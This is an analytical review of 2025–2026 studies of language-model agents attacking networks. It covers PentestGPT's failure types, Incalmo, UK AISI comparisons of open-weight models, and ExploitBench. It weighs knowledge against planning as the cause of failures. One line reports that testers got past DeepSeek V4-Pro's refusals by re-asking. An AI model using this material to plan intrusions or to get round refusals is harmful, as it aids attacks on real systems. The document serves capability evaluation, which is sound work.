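Breaking into a network takes more steps than most of the tasks described so far, and a step on one machine may depend on something the attacker found on another. In a 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues compared short and long attacks on three sets of targets: 104 web challenges, which typically take one to three steps; the 13 single machines from the group's 2023 study; and a network of five Windows machines, where a successful attack takes a chain of 5 to 10 steps.

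The researchers tested five harnesses, including PentestGPT and VulnBot, with four models each and reported the best of three attempts. The table shows the range of scores across the harnesses.

| Model | Web challenges solved | Single machines (of 13) | Network machines (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27–39% | 4–6 | 0–1 |
| GPT-5 | 40–49% | 4–8 | 1–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35–44% | 4–6 | 0–2 |
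| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37–46% | 4–7 | 0–2 |

### Type A and Type B failures

Two of the researchers independently labelled 200 failed runs, 40 from each harness, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They do not report how often they agreed before the discussion.

In a Type A failure, the agent describes the right attack but cannot carry it out, for example because it lacks a tool or gets the command wrong. In a Type B failure, the agent plans badly or loses track of what it has found, even though its successful tool use earlier in the run suggests it has the tools and knowledge it needs.

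| Type | Failure | Share of the 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | Missing tool or incorrect syntax | 26% |
| A | Misread output or gap in knowledge | 16% |
| B | Forgetting a finding, such as login details | 18% |
| B | Committing to one path too early and missing easier ones | 16% |
| B | Poor balance between exploring and attacking, such as endless reconnaissance | 12% |
| B | Completing separate stages without joining them into an attack | 12% |

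Type A accounts for 42% of the failures and Type B for 58%. The definitions don't support treating Type A as missing knowledge and Type B as weak coherence. Type A requires the agent to describe the right attack, which it cannot do if it never recognises the weakness. That failure fits Type B instead if the agent ran a successful scan earlier, even though the scan doesn't show that the model knew how to exploit what the scan found.

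### What changes as the chain gets longer

Deng and colleagues report that better tooling eliminates 68% of failures on the web challenges, while 79% of failures on the network persist whatever tools the agent has. They conclude that planning and memory become the main obstacle in longer attacks. This is plausible because small errors add up over many steps, even when the model has the knowledge each step requires.

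But gaps in knowledge also add up over a longer attack. If a model doesn't know how to do one step in 20, chosen at random, a two-step attack has about a 10% chance of including a step it doesn't know, and an eight-step attack has about a 34% chance. Longer chains are therefore harder under either explanation.

The definition of Type B also makes failures in long runs more likely to be classed as Type B. An agent attacking a network will probably have used some tool successfully before it fails, which the researchers treat as evidence that it had adequate knowledge. An agent that fails at the first step of a web challenge may not have done so. The same lack of knowledge could therefore count as Type A in a short run and Type B in a long one.

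Besides length, the web challenges and the Windows network also differ in the weaknesses, software and tools they involve. The researchers did not follow Zhao's recommendation to test the same attack at several lengths.

The overall split of 42% to 58% depends on which runs the researchers sampled. They write that they sampled in proportion across the three sets of targets. If that meant in proportion to the number of targets, about 85% of the runs would come from web challenges. Type A would then account for at least 58% of all failures, assuming the 68% figure is right. For Type A's share to be 42%, the sample must have included many more runs on the harder targets.

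### Adding documentation and estimating difficulty

Besides labelling failures, Deng and colleagues gave PentestGPT documentation for tools it had been missing or misusing, and its score on the web challenges rose from 27% to 38%. Documentation does not help a model keep track of a plan, so the gain shows that some failures came from not knowing how to use the tools.

The documentation helped less than the labels would suggest. PentestGPT had failed 73% of the challenges, and the documentation cut that by 11 percentage points, or 15% of the failures. If better tooling could fix 68% of the failures, the score should have reached about 77%. Documentation is only one kind of tooling, but the paper does not explain how the researchers arrived at 68%.

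The proposed explanation for Type B failures is that agents cannot tell how difficult a line of attack is while pursuing it, so they stay too long on bad paths or leave good ones too soon. The proposed remedy combines four signals into a difficulty score: the estimated number of steps remaining, the strength of the evidence so far, how full the context window is, and how often attempts on that path have succeeded. The harness uses the score to decide whether to keep exploring, attack or drop the path.

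The researchers say that adding this estimate cut Type B failures from 58% to 27% and left the rate of Type A failures unchanged. This makes sense only if both figures are shares of the original set of runs, because if they were shares of the remaining failures, Type A would have had to rise to 73%. In a set of 200 runs, Type B failures would fall from 116 to 54 while Type A stayed at 84.

A result like that would be good evidence that the two types have different causes. However, the claim appears only in the paper's introduction, without details of which systems or targets the researchers used or who labelled the new runs. The difference was more modest in a smaller test, where the researchers tuned their search method on 30 runs against other machines. Agents completed 68.4% of sub-tasks when the search ignored difficulty in choosing a path and 73.8% when it took difficulty into account.

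### PentestGPT v2

The difficulty estimate is part of PentestGPT v2, a new harness that the researchers tested by adding its components one at a time. The table shows the results with GPT-5.2, which reasoned before acting.

| Components | Web challenges solved | Single machines (of 13) | Network machines (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic harness | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tools and a reference library | 68% | 9 | 2 |
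| With difficulty-guided search as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With external memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

On the network, adding only tools and reference material did not help, even though the material covered attacks on this kind of network. This supports the researchers' view that planning and memory were the obstacle. But each later gain was a single machine, and the harness already had the tools and library by then. The new planner may have needed that material to succeed, much as Llama 3.1 8B needed both hints and aids on the Linux machines. The researchers did not test planning and memory without the library.

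The web results fit the theory less well. Tools and reference material added 14 points, while search and memory added 17. If most failures on short tasks came from inadequate tooling, the tools and reference material should have added more.

Deng and colleagues have an interest in PentestGPT v2 succeeding, and an outside test was much less favourable. In *MazeRunner*, PentestGPT v2 completed 36.2% of sub-tasks on ten machines released in 2026, compared with 34.2% for Claude Code, a general programming agent. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper attributes the earlier high scores to solutions the agent found online, which the new test did not allow.

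That test also comes from an interested party, since the MazeRunner team was promoting its own rival harness, which scored 47.7%. That harness keeps a record of tasks and clues and reviews failed steps. It ran on the same model as the other two, so its higher score cannot come from greater stored knowledge in the model. In a live competition, where solutions stayed unpublished until the season ended, PentestGPT v2 completed 10 of 13 new machines. That run had no plain agent for comparison, so the result does not show how much the planning contributed.

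### A direct test of forgetting

An experiment in the PentestGPT v2 paper provides better evidence about memory. Deng and colleagues wrote 50 short tasks, each with a clear correct response, such as finding a password in earlier output and trying to log in with it. They added realistic but unnecessary tool output to fill between 10% and 90% of the context window.

Accuracy stayed above 90% until the context window was 40% full, then fell to 78% when it was 60% full and 61% when it was 80% full. The tasks were the same throughout, so a lack of security knowledge cannot explain the decline. Of the errors beyond the 40% point, 42% involved ignoring earlier information and 31% inventing tool output. More text alone can therefore make both kinds of error more common.

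The three models in this test (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) have context windows of 128,000 tokens or more. A small model with an 8,000-token window would reach the 40% mark after 3,200 tokens, while GPT-4o would reach it after about 51,000. It is unclear whether accuracy depends on the share of the window in use or on the amount of text, so the 40% threshold may not hold for small models.

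### When a planning failure hides missing knowledge

Cochise, one of the original five harnesses, has built-in knowledge of attacks on Windows networks. With GPT-4o, it was the only harness to take over any machine on the network. It took over two with each of the other models, while the other four harnesses never took over more than one. On the single machines, it did no better than the others, and usually worse. Its advantage on the network suggests that knowledge mattered there too, although Deng and colleagues attribute most of the failures there to planning and memory.

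One of their case studies shows how the two can be confused. On a difficult machine, the original PentestGPT obtained scrambled passwords and tried 47 times to crack them, without considering that the site might have a weakness in how it compared passwords. The researchers describe this as premature commitment, which is a Type B failure. PentestGPT v2 also started by cracking passwords, but when its difficulty score rose, it looked for alternatives and found a description of the weakness in its reference library. It needed both better planning and the knowledge in the library.

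PentestGPT v2 failed on only one of the 13 machines, which used a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified the service and tried and failed three times to test it, and then the harness dropped that line of attack. The researchers explain that their difficulty score cannot distinguish a hard problem from an unfamiliar one, because both produce repeated failures, so what looks like an abandoned plan in the transcript may be a result of this limitation.

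They also argue that Type B failures persist largely regardless of the model, but they publish no breakdown of the labels by model. Their results show some progress between models. GPT-5.2 took over two network machines with the basic harness, while GPT-4o took over none with four of the original five harnesses. CyberScoop reported that by 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts.

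### Leaving execution to other software

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested *Incalmo*, a system that divides an attack between a language model and conventional software (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025). The model chooses among five broad actions: scan a network, move to another machine, escalate privileges, search for information, or copy data out. The software then carries out the chosen action. Incalmo also stores information found during the attack and can suggest routes to a target.

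The researchers built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of five attempts obtained a critical asset, such as a database or control of an important machine. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 networks with Incalmo and on three with the best existing harness, which let it write its own commands.

On ten of these networks, the researchers compared smaller commercial models using Incalmo with larger ones working without it.

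| Models | Networks where they obtained any critical asset | Networks where they obtained all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models with Incalmo | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Larger models without Incalmo | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The smaller models include Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o mini, but their developers do not disclose their sizes, so they may not be small in the sense used here. Still, the comparison shows that the harness can matter more than the choice of model. With Incalmo, each of the ten models tested succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks.

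### Did the models plan well and execute badly?

One interpretation is that the models could already plan an attack and only needed help carrying it out. Anthropic suggests this about Claude Sonnet 3.5, based on a simulation of the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. With Incalmo, the model obtained data from all 48 databases. Without it, the model searched its own computer for files, decided the environment was too restricted, and gave up before finding the target network.

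Sonnet 3.5 therefore never reached the step that required exploiting a weakness, so it is unclear from the failed run whether it knew how. Its visible mistake was misjudging its situation at the start. The later Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the weakness from memory and completed the attack without Incalmo in two of five attempts. But it still made no meaningful progress without Incalmo on five of nine simulated networks.

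Singer and colleagues also found that models chose actions poorly in the runs without Incalmo. On the two networks they examined most closely, between 47% and 90% of the tasks that models attempted were irrelevant to the attack, and between 6% and 41% were executed incorrectly. Incalmo helps with planning as well as execution, because it limits the model to five broad actions, which leaves fewer irrelevant options, and does part of the planning itself by suggesting routes.

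One experiment replaced the five broad actions with 19 narrower ones, such as reading a file or exploiting a particular weakness. The models no longer had to write the underlying commands, and they could still look up stored findings and possible routes, but none of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. Mistakes in writing commands or exploits therefore cannot fully explain the earlier failures.

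Narrower actions require the model to make more decisions in the right order, so it has more chances to go wrong. This fits the coherence explanation. But the broad actions also contain expert knowledge about which small steps belong together and which exploit suits a particular machine. A model could fail with the narrower actions because it loses track of the steps or because it lacks that knowledge.

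Another experiment kept the broad actions but removed the model's access to the stored findings and suggested routes. Models then succeeded on one to five fewer networks. Both had helped, but less than the broad actions, since removing the broad actions had reduced successes to zero.

Singer and colleagues also tried having Sonnet 3.5 carry out the actions as well as choose them. It failed on all three test networks when it carried out all five kinds of action, but succeeded on all three when it handled only movement between machines and conventional software handled the other four. It evidently knew enough for that part of the attack. It may have failed when handling all five because errors accumulated across the parts, although a single weak part could also have stopped it.

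Some errors remained even with Incalmo. In one run, Haiku 3.5 took over the same 15 web servers twice, losing 35 minutes. Other models obtained one critical asset and stopped without requesting routes to the rest. These errors seem to be failures to keep track of the goal. Sonnet 4 failed on three networks where it needed to scan from inside the network as well as from outside, and the researchers suspect that it did not understand why the results would differ. If so, it lacked knowledge about planning an attack, which better software for individual steps does not fix.

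### What this means for small models

Incalmo is ordinary software, so anyone who can run it can give a weaker model part of the ability that a stronger one has learned. That could help weaker models gain the ability sooner, but only for attacks already built into the software. Anthropic notes that the developers made some of Incalmo's tools with the test scenarios in mind and that the simulated networks had no active defences.

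Neither study shows that small models would benefit as much. Singer and colleagues tried both open-weight and commercial models with Incalmo but obtained meaningful results only from the commercial ones. Without Incalmo, DeepSeek and Llama 3 models did not follow instructions and could not run commands correctly. These failures are more basic than most of those Deng and colleagues labelled, and resemble Llama 3 8B's errors on the Linux machines. A model has to stop making such errors before better planning software can help it. The Qwen3 4B model that Normann and colleagues trained suggests that newer small models can avoid them, but none of these studies tested one on a network.

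## Open-weight models in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested open-weight models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The two models in its July 2026 comparison, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are far too large for consumer hardware. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran both developers' models on cloud servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

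The comparison therefore provides no direct evidence about small models. It matters for transfer because it shows how soon open-weight models gain an ability that closed models already have.

### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

To measure the lag on each of two kinds of test, AISI matched each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates.

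Each of the 70 short tasks requires a particular skill, such as reverse engineering or web exploitation. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight require at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The long test, called "The Last Ones", is a single chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model attempted it ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

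| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| 32-step attack | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the long attack may be longer than AISI's summary figure, because Sonnet 4.5 was already behind the best closed models when it came out.

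CAISI also found, using different benchmarks, that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 have similar hacking ability, so the 4-month figure does not depend on AISI's tasks alone. Refusals had little effect on AISI's results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a short task, and the testers got around this by asking again.

### The stall after step 11

On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of the long attack with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled.

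GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at separate skills but fell behind when it had to combine them in a long attack, which looks like weak coherence. Irregular describes the same pattern in other models, and Deng and colleagues attribute most failures in longer chains to problems with planning and memory.

A gap in knowledge could produce the same result. Suppose GLM-5.2 lacks one skill that Opus 4.6 has. If only one of the 70 short tasks requires that skill, lacking it lowers the average score by at most 1.4 percentage points. But if step 12 of the attack requires it, the model never reaches the remaining 20 steps. Two models can have nearly equal averages on short tasks and very different results on a long attack, even if both are perfectly coherent.

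The difference between the two lags is also imprecise. For GLM-5.2, it comes entirely from matching Opus 4.5 in one case and Opus 4.6 in the other, and those models came out three months apart. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than short tasks.

The harness could also have contributed. In a related AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), each model summarised its older history when the total passed 130,000 tokens. The paper describes the set-up for its runs of "The Last Ones" as nearly identical. Its token limits count the history again each time the harness sends it, so 100 million tokens would allow about 770 rounds at that length, and more when the history is shorter. If the July runs also summarised the history at a similar length, GLM-5.2's later steps depended on summaries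 of summaries, which can lose details. McFadyen and colleagues warn that poor handling of the history can make a model's progress level off below what it is capable of.

AISI says it cannot tell from the record of completed steps whether a model failed because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it could not sustain its planning.

### Data that could separate the causes

The published curve for each model is an average over ten runs, so it doesn't show where each run ended. GLM-5.2's curve would level off near step 11 if every run stopped there, but also if some stopped at step 5 and others at step 17. If all ten runs ended at the same step, that would suggest the model lacks something the step requires, while endings scattered along the chain would suggest occasional errors.

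Researchers could then start the model just before the step where it stalled, with a short, accurate list of everything found so far. If it completed the step, the earlier failure probably came from the length of the run rather than a lack of skill. If it still failed but succeeded once someone explained the technique, it had lacked knowledge. AISI has not published such a test.

The closest available data come from *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that links publicly known weaknesses into chains of three machines. An attacker can reach each machine only after taking over the one before. The system produced 287 chains, each placed in networks of four sizes, for a total of 1,148 networks. Four models each attempted every network once, with limits of 300 rounds and one hour.

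The table shows the results when the researchers told the models which services to attack, which known weaknesses those services had and which login details the models needed, but not how to exploit anything. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GPT-5.6 Luna is a closed OpenAI model.

| Model | Took the first machine | Took all three | Share of runs with the first machine that went on to take all three |
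|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% |

The models did better on the second and third machines, once they reached them, than on the first. Kimi K3 took the first machine in 74% of runs, the second in 87% of the runs that reached it, and the third in 87% of the runs that reached it. After taking the first machine, GLM-5.2 had a 65.6% chance of taking the other two, which corresponds to about 81% for each if the rate was the same for both, compared with 63% for the first. The same calculation gives the other two models a higher rate on the later machines as well. Jiang and colleagues emphasise that between a quarter and a half of the runs that took the first machine failed to finish, but finishing required taking two more machines.

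These results show no sign that the later stages were harder for the models than the first. If the models had been losing track as the attack went on, their success rate per machine should have fallen. The comparison is imperfect, because the runs that got past the first machine may have been on easier chains, and three machines are a short chain compared with 32 steps.

### What happens when nobody names the weaknesses

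Jiang and colleagues also ran the models with less information. Given only the entry address and the goal, GLM-5.2 took over all three machines in 10.8% of runs. A map of the network raised this to 14.9%, and naming the services, weaknesses and login details raised it to 41.2%. The other three models improved in similar proportions.

A larger set of Kimi K3 runs shows how the information affected the later part of the attack. The last column is calculated from the published outcomes.

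| Information given to Kimi K3 | Took at least one machine | Took all three | Share of runs with at least one machine that took all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry address and goal | 46% | 15% | 33% |
| Network map as well | 53% | 20% | 38% |
| Services, weaknesses and login details as well | 74% | 56% | 76% |

The attack had the same three stages in every row. After getting in, Kimi K3 finished a third of its runs without the information and three quarters with it. Most of the difference disappeared once the model knew what to look for, so the top row alone doesn't show that the length of the chain caused it.

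This supports the knowledge explanation, although the information also shortened the search, as the hints did on the Linux machines.

Network size had a smaller effect. Adding machines that had no part in the attack raised the number of visible machines from about 7 to about 50 and lowered GLM-5.2's success rate from 46.1% to 36.0%. The extra machines required no new knowledge of weaknesses, so they may have lowered the success rate by distracting the model. GLM-5.2 may also have run out of time, since its median run in the largest networks lasted the full 60 minutes allowed.

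### Kimi K3 and exploit development

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that it did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
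| ExploitBench tasks with full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

The 76% average and GLM-5.2's zero come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which reports the figures in the institutes' charts.

ExploitBench consists of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and earns points for each stage of a working exploit. The model doesn't have to search a network, and the patch shows where the flaw is. The remaining work depends heavily on specialist knowledge of how such software manages memory.

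Kimi K3 completed 60% as many steps of the 32-step attack as the leading models but earned only 42% of their ExploitBench score, and it never reached the final stage. If weak coherence were its only problem, it would probably have trailed furthest on the 32-step attack. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the pattern fits a lack of specialist knowledge better than a general inability to sustain long tasks.

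Kang and colleagues' tests on similar browser flaws showed that exploit development also takes persistence, so a low score can include failures of both kinds.

On the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 looks more like the unreliable Model A. It completed the chain in one of its ten runs, so it had, or managed to work out, everything the attack required. The other nine runs averaged about 15 steps. Two closed models completed the chain in six and seven of their ten runs. Kimi K3's single success does not clearly show that it differs from GLM-5.2, since a model that completes one run in ten on average still has a 35% chance of failing all ten runs.

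Unreliability matters less when attempts are cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help only if DeepSeek sometimes gets past the steps where it usually stops, and only if the attacker can make repeated attempts on the same target.

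### Does distillation explain the gap?

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's training data could explain its weakness at exploits. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so training data copied from its models would contain plenty of programming but very little exploit development. Kimi K3 could then do well on general tests without having learned to develop exploits.

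This is a version of the knowledge explanation. If open-weight developers depend on copying closed models, filters on those models would delay the spread of hacking ability to open-weight models as well as block individual users.

There is little evidence for the distillation explanation, which is The Decoder's own. UK AISI and CAISI do not mention distillation. The Decoder says the results support its explanation because the institutes tested the US models with their filters switched off, which revealed abilities that someone copying the models could not have reached. This shows only that the explanation is possible.

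Models can also trail the leader on this benchmark without any copying. In CAISI's earlier tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, while two other leading closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored 38.1% and 40.7%. Kimi K3's 32% is not far below those two. A better test of the idea would compare Kimi K3's results on topics the filters block with those on equally difficult topics they allow.

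An open-weight developer can quickly make its models better at exploits. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, only two months after releasing GLM-5.2. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. In the announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that both versions share the same base model and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from large amounts of text.

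According to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 had no dedicated cybersecurity training, and its hacking ability emerged as the company expanded reinforcement learning. Over the same period, its score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of general command-line tasks, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. The coherence explanation predicts this pattern. But the scores come from Z.ai itself, and the training tasks may still have included security exercises. Z.ai also acknowledges that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and confirming weaknesses than at deeper exploitation or complete attacks.

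### XBOW's tests of cheaper models

*The Rise of Affordable Models*, by XBOW, a company that sells AI-driven security testing, reports a similar lag. XBOW has a commercial interest in concluding that cheap models are becoming dangerous, because customers who believe this have more reason to buy its testing. Its tests do have the advantage of using real software. XBOW takes versions of open-source web applications in which it has already found weaknesses, and measures whether a model can rediscover and exploit those weaknesses from outside, without seeing the source code.

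In these tests, GLM-5.2 performed like a strong closed model from several months earlier. Muse Spark 1.1, a lower-cost model from Meta, came just below Opus 4.6. XBOW judged that Mythos Preview was still clearly stronger, but expects open-weight developers to reach its level in about six months.

XBOW also found that GLM can make real progress when it has more time. This suggests that GLM, like DeepSeek V3.2 on the Linux machines, has much of the necessary knowledge. XBOW argues that attackers care less about having the best model than about finding one weakness before the cost becomes too high. On AISI's network, however, GLM-5.2 stalled despite a budget of 100 million tokens. One difference is that a model searching a web application can abandon a dead end and look for another weakness, whereas a model working through a chain of steps may have to get past a particular one to continue.

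### A shorter lag behind a faster frontier

Later estimates of the lag are similar. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier on an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI.

A shorter lag in months can mean a larger difference in ability if progress has sped up. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the leader can complete tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as a model 6 to 10 months behind can. AISI has since reported faster growth. If the length doubles every four months, the leader can complete tasks 2 to 3.4 times as long as a model only 4 to 7 months behind can.

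AISI has meanwhile tested closed models on harder networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

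During these runs, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. A model that can do this doesn't need to know every technique in advance, because it can learn some of what it's missing during the attack, provided it stays coherent long enough to use what it learns.

AISI has reported no results for open-weight models on that network, and it cautions that its July estimate does not predict whether they will repeat the more recent jumps. As of late October 2026, AISI had published no further comparison of open-weight models' hacking ability after Kimi K3, and none of models that fit on one graphics card. Those small models are also open-weight, so the best of them cannot be closer to the frontier than the best open-weight model overall.
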